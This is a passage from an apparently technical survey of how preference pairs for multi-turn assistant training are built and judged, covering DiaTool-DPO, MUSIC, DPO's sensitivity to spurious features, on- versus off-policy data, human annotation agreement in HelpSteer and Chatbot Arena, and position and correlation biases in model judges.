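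The pairs have a built-in difference in length. Where details are missing, the chosen conversation averages 4.1 turns and the rejected one 2.8, because asking takes time. Where the assistant should refuse, the chosen conversation has one turn and the rejected one averages 2.3. A plain sum over turns would give longer conversations larger scores in the DPO comparison, so the method uses a weighted average. With *T* turns, it scores a conversation as

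$$\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t = 1$$

where $a_t$ is the assistant's message at turn *t* and earlier turns receive more weight. On a Korean benchmark, this normalisation raised the score for asking about missing details from 0.778 to 0.917. Before any preference training, the Llama 3 model had scored 0.639. Its score for refusing impossible requests rose from 0.826 to 0.913. All of these figures come from single runs.

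The rejected conversations were essential to this result. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the chosen conversations, its score for asking questions when it should rose to 0.806, but its score for correct tool calls fell from 0.843 to 0.457. With DiaTool-DPO, which also uses the rejected conversations, the tool-call score was 0.857. The rejected conversation asks too much in 5,181 of the training pairs and too little in another 5,181, so the data do not favor asking questions in general.

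Refusals lack this balance, as they are wrong in 5,303 pairs and right in only 1,129. This may explain why another eight-billion-parameter model became worse at refusing after the training, with its score dropping from 0.913 to 0.826. Jung and colleagues also attribute the drop to this imbalance.

### MUSIC: degrading one of two parallel conversations

Many faults in a conversation, such as inconsistency, only appear over several turns. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that most preference datasets contain either single exchanges or pairs of conversations that differ only in the last message. Their method creates pairs that differ throughout, which are used to train reward models rather than assistants.

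MUSIC cuts an existing conversation at a random turn and continues it twice, for up to five turns each. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant. In the chosen branch, the assistant responds normally. In the rejected branch, the assistant follows a hidden prompt to invent a request closely related to the user's but different in meaning, and to answer that request well. If the user asks how long a football game lasts, the assistant might explain how long the season lasts. The invented request does not appear in the transcript, so the reply reads as a fluent answer to the wrong question.

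This makes the losing response worse without making it clumsy, so a reward model cannot rely on bad writing to identify it. However, each simulated user reads only their own branch, so a user who keeps getting the wrong answer may repeat the question or complain. A reward model could then learn to detect the complaint instead of the fault.

Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 existing ones and trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of mainly single exchanges, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. In a second test, the new reward model picked the best of two, four or eight candidate responses at each of three turns. A judge preferred the resulting conversations to those guided by the original reward model, and the margin generally grew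 with the number of candidates.

That judge was again Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also written the extra training data and simulated the user in the test. The result could partly reflect the reward model learning to favor the responses Gemini rates highly. The experiment also has no comparison with 31,000 extra ordinary pairs, so it cannot separate the effect of multi-turn differences from that of more data.

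### Learning the wrong difference

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO does with the differences between chosen and rejected responses. Let $\pi_w(y \mid s)$ be the probability that *y* appears as the chosen response in state *s*, and $\pi_l(y \mid s)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

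$$\pi(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid s)}{\pi_l(y \mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula contains no term for quality. Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones use bullet points, and they differ in no other way. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the exponent is 10, so the odds that the model uses bullet points rise by a factor of about 3,300. Real training stops short of this minimum but moves in the same direction.

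Geng and colleagues demonstrated the effect with bold headings. They started with a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response, and used training pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The model had learned to add headings, and went far beyond the number in the examples. In the same way, a dataset in which clarifying questions are slightly shorter than the rejected answers could push a model towards ever shorter replies.

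Differences between source models are harder to notice, and they can also keep the trained model from learning the intended lesson. The size of each DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the current policy's implied scores for the chosen and rejected responses. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when the chosen response leads by five points. If the model can gain such a lead by favouring GPT-4o's style, it will learn almost nothing more about content from that pair.

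*More is Less* reports this pattern in safety training for six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, yet the models remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The safest models came from pairs in which the model had written both responses and a reward model had picked the best and the worst. All the methods scored about the same on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests did not reveal the differences in safety.

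A simple linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own much more clearly than it separated two responses by the same model. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because a classifier can also use real differences, such as whether a response refuses a harmful request.

ACT's first phase has a similar weakness, because the winning responses come from the dataset and Gemini writes all the losing ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that Gemini's responses may be so unlike the model's own that the pairs are too easy. That would help explain why replacing Gemini's responses with the model's own samples worked better.

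### Varying features independently

Whether a reward model can tell two features apart depends on which combinations of them it has seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the name latent overlap for their version of the overlap condition, in which every combination of the features that affect preferences must have some chance of appearing. A dataset in which clarifying questions are always short violates it:

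| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | "Ninety minutes." | An explanation of halves, stoppage time and extra time |
| **Asks** | "Which kind of football do you mean?" | Never appears |

Suppose that a response gains *q* points for asking a question and *k* points for being short, and that every pair sets a short question against a long answer. If people choose the question 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives *q + k* = 1. The data fit *q* = 1 and *k* = 0, meaning that people like being asked, just as well as *q* = 0 and *k* = 1, meaning that people like brevity. A reward model that learns the second set of values will score "Ninety minutes" above the long answer and add no points for asking. Collecting more pairs of the same kind cannot separate the two explanations.

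Adding short answers helps. Comparing a short question with a short answer isolates *q*, and comparing a short answer with a long one isolates *k*. But the data still has no long questions, so the reward model's scores for them depend on the assumption that length affects questions and answers alike. That may be false, because extra detail could make a simple answer tedious but a question more useful, as in "Ninety minutes for association football, or sixty minutes of regulation play for American football. Which did you mean?"

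Even a partial loss of overlap can make a reward model less accurate. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following, described earlier, the true preference was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. When the two had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the reward model was right on 67.8% of test examples with a similar correlation and 59.7% of those where the correlation was negative. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. With unlimited data, a model could still separate the two features at that level, but real datasets are finite.

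The remedy is to vary the features independently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs that differ in a single feature. For clarifying questions, this means writing short and long versions of both the question and the answer, ideally with the same model. Each question is then compared with the answer of the same length, and each short version with the long version of the same type. The dialogue states should also vary, so that asking is right in some and wrong in others, as in DiaTool-DPO.

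Changing only one feature of a response is difficult because it often changes another. The long question above also contains provisional answers, so people might prefer it for those rather than for its length. Developers can check for such confounds by training a simple classifier on the responses without the conversations. If the right action depends on the state, the classifier should have difficulty predicting the preferred response. If it predicts it easily, the developer should find out which feature it is using.

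### Whether the trained model should write the responses

Responses are *on-policy* if they come from the model being trained and *off-policy* if they come from anywhere else. On-policy pairs correct the model's actual behavior and avoid differences between source models. *CroCo* (2026), which builds preference pairs across languages from a model's own responses, also trained EuroLLM-9B on off-policy responses from aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas on-policy training had won in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but aya-3B is also smaller than EuroLLM-9B.

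On-policy responses are not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...?*, compared them with off-policy responses to the same prompts, using the same preference model to choose the winners. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that corrects for response length, after one round of DPO.

| Model | Before training | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
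|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

After a first round on off-policy pairs, Zephyr began to gain more from its own responses. A second round on these raised its win rate to 33.3%, while more off-policy pairs raised it only to 23.8%. The researchers propose that a model first needs varied examples of what people prefer and later benefits from high-quality examples close to its own output. This would explain why Llama, which had already been trained extensively, gained more from its own responses from the start.

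A related reason is that DPO has no direct way to raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the data, according to a theorem from Pan and colleagues. If a weak model's training data contains only its own responses, the response it most needs to learn may never appear. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise concludes that the range and quality of the sampled responses affect what DPO can learn.

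Pan and colleagues raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by replacing some off-policy data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model in training. When the chosen responses were good, replacing 10% of the data raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2. When the chosen responses were poor, replacing 10% raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. With good chosen responses, the mixture also lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 58.6 to 56.7.

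Most of these experiments use single prompts, and Pan and colleagues kept only the opening turns from one of their datasets. ACT's results without on-policy sampling are more direct evidence about follow-up responses, but they come from one model and 50 conversations.

### How far apart the two responses should be

Pan and colleagues scored responses with a reward model and sorted them into five quality levels. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the chosen response from low to best increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best one, the score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 as the quality of the rejected response changed. Keeping the chosen responses identical and widening the quality gap by using worse rejected ones raised the score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

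Geng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They built 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, always marking the larger model's response as the chosen one. The quality gap between the paired responses strongly predicted the average score on 11 tests, but gaps wider than about 0.55 on a five-point scale brought no further gain. Improving the chosen responses made little difference once they matched the level of the model in training. Training on pairs that favored a three-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a model half that size raised the average from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same model on its original dataset, which was built with much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave an average of 63.0.

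Both groups started from the same eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, so the starting point cannot explain the disagreement. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Pan and colleagues found a large effect of chosen-response quality on AlpacaEval 2, but in the same comparison their maths score rose only from 79.3 to 80.4 and their general knowledge score from 61.4 to 64.8. Their worst chosen responses may also have fallen below the level of the model being trained, and Geng and colleagues found smaller gains in that case too.

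A clear gap in quality between the preferred and rejected responses does not guarantee that training will improve the model. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer the largest Qwen model's responses over those of the next two sizes down, and the training made it worse. They suspect that both responses in each pair were much better than anything the trained model would have written, so lowering the probability of the rejected one suppressed good behaviour.

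For most datasets, it makes sense to pair a chosen response at least as good as the model's own with a rejected one that is noticeably worse. Using a much weaker model to write the rejected response widens the gap but brings little benefit, and it adds differences in style that the trained model may learn instead of the difference in quality.

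## Asking people which response is better

A paid annotator can read someone else's conversation and choose between two responses that continue it. Alternatively, people can chat with an assistant themselves and choose between two replies to their own message. Annotators have time to check facts but must guess what the user wanted. People judging replies to their own messages don't have to guess, but they may not know whether an answer is correct.

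### Choosing between replies to one's own message

Anthropic described an early dataset of this kind, HH-RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Both replies followed the same history, so each comparison gave a valid preference pair, even late in a conversation. But the chosen reply became part of the history for the next turn, so later comparisons mostly come from conversations that had gone the way the worker liked.

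HH-RLHF is now mainly of historical interest. At one stage, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. In a later review of such datasets, Wang and colleagues rate its quality poor because the models were weak by today's standards and the project had few checks on its annotators.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that offers the public a similar comparison. A visitor types a message and sees replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either reply, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at more than three million votes.

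Visitors who can't decide can keep chatting. Each new message then goes to both models, and each model continues from its own earlier reply. From the second turn on, the two responses follow different histories, so the vote compares two whole conversations. This rarely matters for ranking models, because the average conversation in the early data had only 1.3 turns. But the site offers very little to a developer who needs preference pairs at later turns.

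### How HelpSteer3-Preference collects judgements

HelpSteer3-Preference is a large recent example of the other approach, in which annotators judge conversations they took no part in. An earlier section described how its conversations came to contain in-filled replies. From that point, Wang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Two models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response to the user's last message.
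2. Three to five annotators read the conversation independently. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.
3. Each annotator rated both responses separately on five scales, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness.
4. Each then compared the two on a six-point scale, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") through −1 and +1 ("slightly better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better"). The scale had no tie, but an annotator could declare both responses invalid.
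5. Each wrote one or two sentences explaining the choice.
6. The researchers discarded any sample in which someone had declared both responses invalid. From the rest they kept the three scores closest to one another, and discarded the sample if even those three spanned more than two points. The rounded average of the three became the label.

The resulting dataset contains 40,476 samples. Slightly under half are general requests, and the rest cover science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

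Asking for a comparison as well as separate ratings captures distinctions that the ratings miss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the dataset's predecessor, which used the same scale, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would commit to a choice and look closely at small differences, but this also forces annotators to choose when they have no real preference.

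### What an agreement of 0.89 measures

To measure agreement, the researchers use quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is how often one annotator gives score *i* and another gives score *j* to the same pair, and $e_{ij}$ is how often this would happen if their scores were unrelated. Full agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the distance is squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

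HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890, which by the usual conventions is very high. But the calculation comes after step 6, when the researchers have already removed the scores that disagree most. For the predecessor, Wang and colleagues report the figure at each stage:

| Judgements included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 0.489 |
| The three closest per pair, without pairs where these span more than two points | 0.843 |
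| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

Suppose five annotators compare the answer "ninety minutes" with a question about which kind of football the user means. They give scores of −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2, so three prefer the answer and two prefer the question. The procedure keeps only the three negative scores, so the label becomes "Response 1 is better" and the kappa excludes the two annotators who disagreed.

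With five annotators, the two-point limit never removes anything, because at least three of the five scores must fall on the same side of the scale, and scores on one side span at most two points. Five people scoring at random would always pass, and the kappa among their three closest scores would be above 0.8. The real annotators agreed much more than they would have by chance, as the 0.489 for unfiltered judgements shows. That figure is the better guide to how far people agree when they first see a pair, while 0.890 mostly describes how similar the kept scores are.

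### Why annotators disagree

Studies that keep every annotator's judgement find a lot of disagreement. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs, and agreement (kappa) was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, with the discarded annotations restored, they preferred different responses in 24% of pairs, and kappa was 0.389. Neither percentage includes pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

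The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are differences in taste or in how people read the request, so more careful annotators would not remove them. In the football question, which belongs to the third row, an annotator who assumes association football will think the answer is correct and the clarifying question unnecessary, but one who notices the ambiguity will think the answer is a guess and that asking was sensible. Filtering out disputed pairs therefore tends to remove the requests a model most needs to learn from, where it is hard to decide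 whether to ask or answer.

Keeping only the majority view can also produce a reward model that favors one response almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

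*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models together so that the split among them matches the split among people. If 60% of annotators prefer the clarifying question, reward models holding 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. The paper also proves that a small set of reward models can come close to this for the population as a whole. But the percentages alone don't show which preferences occur together in one person, because infinitely many combinations of individual preferences produce the same percentages. To learn whether the people who like clarifying questions also like short answers, a developer needs to know which judgements came from the same annotator.

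### How often people change their minds

Two annotators may disagree even when they want the same things, because one person can judge the same pair differently on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this. For questions from their own ChatGPT histories, participants compared an answer that drew on facts about them with one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

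| First judgement | Same response preferred after three days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Suppose each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability *p*, independently on the two days. The person then picks the same response twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. Under these assumptions, a reward model that predicted everyone's settled preferences perfectly would match only 80% of the labels from a single session. For slight preferences, it would match about 71%. The calculation treats every change as a switch to the other response, although some participants may have moved to the scale's "about the same" option.

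These figures are rough because only ten people took part, so one or two inconsistent participants could shift all of them. With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The pairs were unusual too, because a model had selected them for large differences in how the answers used personal facts. Still, the result supports the common practice of giving slight preferences less weight. HH-RLHF left out the weakest preferences, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its reward model only on the strong ones. Forcing a choice, as the HelpSteer scale does, probably produces more slight preferences that people would later reverse.

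Over longer periods, people also become harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that did not change in that time. For 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain it. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. Developers can therefore combine comparisons from different months more safely than verdicts on whether a response is acceptable. To correct such verdicts, Chen and colleagues recommend including some unchanged models in every period as a reference.

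### When the judge is not the user

Annotators can agree with one another and still choose the response the user would have liked less, so high agreement alone does not make the labels valid. In the football example, five annotators might all assume association football when the user was asking about the Super Bowl. They also have no stake in the answer, while the user might.

The obvious remedy is to let people judge replies to their own questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users did not generally prefer replies that mentioned their job or hobbies, though an outside annotator might have counted such mentions in a reply's favour. When the model was instructed to use personal facts where relevant, users preferred its answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without personal facts in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged it to bring in personal facts whenever possible, the figures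 were 34.6% and 49.3%.

But users are worse at spotting errors, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck 160 Arena comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of comparisons and 90% in the other. The researchers attribute most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also often preferred replies with links that didn't work.

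Users' judgements are also harder to check, because only the user knows what they meant. A second annotator can dispute the facts in a response, but can't tell whether the user was thinking of the Super Bowl. The people who volunteer may be unusual too: Chiang and colleagues expect Arena's visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy testing new models. Many such visitors don't rely on the answers they get, and neither do crowdworkers who invent a request because the job requires one. Both groups know what they meant, but a bad answer has almost no consequences for them.

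### Judging before the conversation continues

An annotator who sees only the next message has to imagine what would follow. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines state that the conversation may continue and that the best response is sometimes a clarifying question rather than an attempt at the task. This should reduce the bias against questions, but annotators still have to guess whether the user would answer and whether the model would use the answer well.

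People have to guess somewhat less when they can interact with the models before judging. In Arena, a visitor can answer one model's clarifying question and see what happens, but the same message also goes to the other model. Suppose a visitor asks how long a football game lasts, and one model asks "Which kind of football?" while the other says "ninety minutes". The visitor's reply, "American", answers the first model but also corrects the second. Both models can use that information in their next response, so the comparison hides much of the benefit of having asked.

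Another option is to show annotators a whole conversation, as *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did for conversations that mix text and images. Annotators first rated individual turns and then the conversation as a whole, including whether the assistant had recognised the crucial steps. Some replies scored well individually even though the conversation drifted from what the user had asked for and left out important steps.

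Whole-conversation ratings are harder to use for training because a low score does not show which reply caused the problem. When the researchers trained models to predict the annotators' preferences, judgements of individual turns worked better than judgements of whole conversations. The annotators were also still judging conversations they had not taken part in. Language models had written both the follow-up questions and the replies, so nobody in these conversations had a need for the assistant to meet. Double-turn labelling, covered in a later section, ties each judgement to one response by showing annotators only the exchange that directly follows it.

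### When people write the questions they judge

Letting people judge their own conversations brings back the confounding in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts, because what people ask is related to what they like. Suppose a cardiologist asks about a rare drug interaction and chooses a technical reply over a plain one, while a layperson asks about a common cold and chooses the plain reply. We can't tell from these choices whether experts like technical replies or whether questions about rare drug interactions need them.

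The difference matters when a patient just prescribed that drug asks the same question as the cardiologist. A reward model that has learned the second explanation will score the technical reply higher, though the patient may not understand it. More data of the same kind won't help if laypeople never ask such questions, because it won't include any layperson's judgement of the replies.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect with HH-RLHF, which has a similar structure. Workers looking for helpful replies wrote ordinary requests, while workers testing for harm wrote provocative ones, so a judge's goal always matched the type of prompt. Other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, for example by marking which reply to a provocative prompt was more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often goal and prompt type matched in training.

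Every reward model received the judge's goal. The basic model treated the goal as one more input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each goal, and its training discouraged it from encoding text features that revealed the judge's goal. The table shows how often each model picked the right response.

| Goal matches prompt type in training | Basic, matched tests | Adversarial, matched tests | Basic, mismatched tests | Adversarial, mismatched tests |
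|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 67.6% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% (original pattern) | 64.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

With the original pattern, both models were only slightly better than chance on mismatched tests, but more accurate on matched tests than they were without confounding. A developer who tested the reward model on more data from the same source would conclude that the confounded dataset was better.

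The adversarial model also needed some mismatched examples in its training data. When these made up 10% of the data, its accuracy on mismatched tests rose by 5.4 points, more than half of the 10.2 points it gained when they made up 50%. The basic model gained only one point from the first 10%. A small number of mismatched examples can help a lot, but only if the developer records who is judging and trains the model to use that information. The benefit in practice may be smaller, since the experiment used artificial labels and assumed that the developer knew each judge's goal.

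The most direct way to obtain such combinations is to assign prompts at random, so that laypeople also judge replies about rare drug interactions. But a layperson given a cardiologist's question has no use for the answer and can only guess what the cardiologist needed. Random assignment removes the confounding by having users judge replies to questions they didn't ask, as outside annotators do.

Outside annotation can be confounded too. HelpSteer3-Preference sent programming questions to software engineers and multilingual conversations to a different company's annotators. The annotators of the multilingual conversations gave cautious scores more often than the others did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual requests may have been easier. Because each group judged a different kind of request, we cannot tell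 from the scores which explanation is right.

Recording more about the annotators reveals some of these differences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators to explain their choices and collecting relevant background, such as their profession or earlier conversations. Even an anonymous label for each annotator is useful. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time someone takes to choose as a sign of how strong their preference is, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear favourite. Because some people are slower than others, the method compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's choices. On artificial data with simulated response times, it performed as well as ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

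Explanations take time to write, and collecting personal background raises privacy concerns. The developer also has to guess in advance which facts will matter. For example, a developer who recorded only someone's profession would not know that the person was asking on behalf of a frightened relative.

A mixed design can reduce the trade-off by having people judge replies to their own questions and to a smaller number of assigned ones. In dialogue, however, assigning the opening question controls only the first turn. The cardiologist and the layperson will react differently to the first reply, so the next message each of them writes will again depend on who they are. To compare their judgements at that point, the developer has to give both of them the same recorded conversation, one that at least one of them did not take part in.

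## Using a model as the judge

A developer can give a language model the conversation and both responses and ask which response is better, instead of hiring annotators to decide. The model can label far more pairs than most developers could pay people to read, but it makes systematic errors of its own.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

The judge's prompt contains the conversation, the responses and instructions about what counts as better. These instructions can decide the label. For example, if a user asks how long a football match lasts, one response might be "ninety minutes" and another might ask which kind of football the user means. A judge instructed to prefer the more complete response will probably choose "ninety minutes", while one instructed to prefer asking whenever a request has two likely readings with different answers will probably choose the question.

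Two older projects established the approach. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic had a model choose between responses by applying written principles. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback (2023) on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

Scoring responses one at a time is cheaper than comparing them, since four responses need four scores but six comparisons. However, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, found that separate scores were often identical for similar responses. Their method, which generates Chinese preference data, combines scoring with comparison:

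1. The judge sees both responses and scores each for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.
2. It scores them again with their positions swapped.
3. The developer averages the eight scores for each response.
4. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one.

Suppose a judge would score response *a* at 7 and response *b* at 7.5, but adds a point to whichever comes first. Response *a* then wins 8 to 7.5 when it comes first and loses 8.5 to 7 when it comes second. Averaging each response's scores over the two orders gives 7.5 for *a* and 8 for *b*, so *b* wins, because the bonus raises both averages by the same half point.

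Recent open models use several versions of this process. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them. The developers combined these scores with measures of language and length, then paired the best eligible response with the worst of the others if the gap was large enough. They collected no human labels because they lacked the resources. *Apertus* (2025) combines existing reward models with a written charter of values, which it uses much as Constitutional AI used principles. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge, trained on the human preferences in HelpSteer3, that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring and ranking them.

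*Olmo 3* (2025) first tried to modernise UltraFeedback with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and newer models to write the responses. The resulting data gave an average of 55.4 on nine tests, no better than the 55.5 from the project's older data. The paper suggests that the responses had all become too good to differ much. Including weaker models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Adding pairs in which a large model's response was assumed to be better than a small one's raised it to 60.4. The 10,000 pairs made specifically for multi-turn conversations also relied on that assumption rather than on a judge.

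### Agreement with people and among models

Jin, Shen and colleagues tested model judges against people on 300 prompts with two responses each. Three PhD students chose a winner or declared a tie, and six models judged the same responses. The averages below come from the published agreement rates for each pair of judges.

| Judges compared | Lowest agreement | Average | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
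| Two people | 76.7% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| A person and a model | 74.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Two models | 89.6% | 92.7% | 96.0% |

The models agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. This can happen simply because models are more consistent. If each person independently gives the usual human verdict 88% of the time, two people agree on about 79% of pairs, but a model that always gives the usual verdict agrees with each person on 88%.

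The choice of pairs also matters. The responses in TaP came from 65 models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, so many pairs may have had an obvious winner. The prompts were standalone questions about university subjects, not conversations.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement between model judges and people. On the 266 of 400 pairs of chat responses where two annotators reached the same verdict, a panel of four open models matched that verdict only 57.1% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have scored 42.1%. The judges were older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In real multi-turn conversations, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with a person about quality in 74 of 80 comparisons, but that person was one of the project's researchers and the only human judge.

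High agreement among models does not show that they are right, because they can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then *k* judges provide as much information as

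$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. On RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better, the panel was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single judge, at 95.5%. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which several models agree will remove some individual mistakes but keep the shared ones. Frauen and colleagues point out that collecting more judgements from a judge that favours long responses, without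 human labels to correct it, only makes the biased estimate more precise.

### Order and cycles

Swapping the order of two responses cannot change which is better, so a judge that reverses its verdict must be wrong at least once. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to summaries of 200 news articles. When four judges had to choose a winner, they reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

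A dialogue prompt usually puts the conversation before the responses, so the same tendency would favour the first response. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study chose the first response about 78% of the time and reversed 55.4% of their verdicts, more than the 50% expected from random choice. Newer models vary widely. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no order effect, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position.

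The usual remedy for position bias is to have the model judge each pair in both orders and keep the pair only if the same response wins twice. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), 307 of 382 pairs passed this test. The test removes verdicts that depend only on position, but it also discards any failing pairs in which one response really is preferable. A pair that passes can still have the wrong label, because a judge can favour the longer response in both orders.

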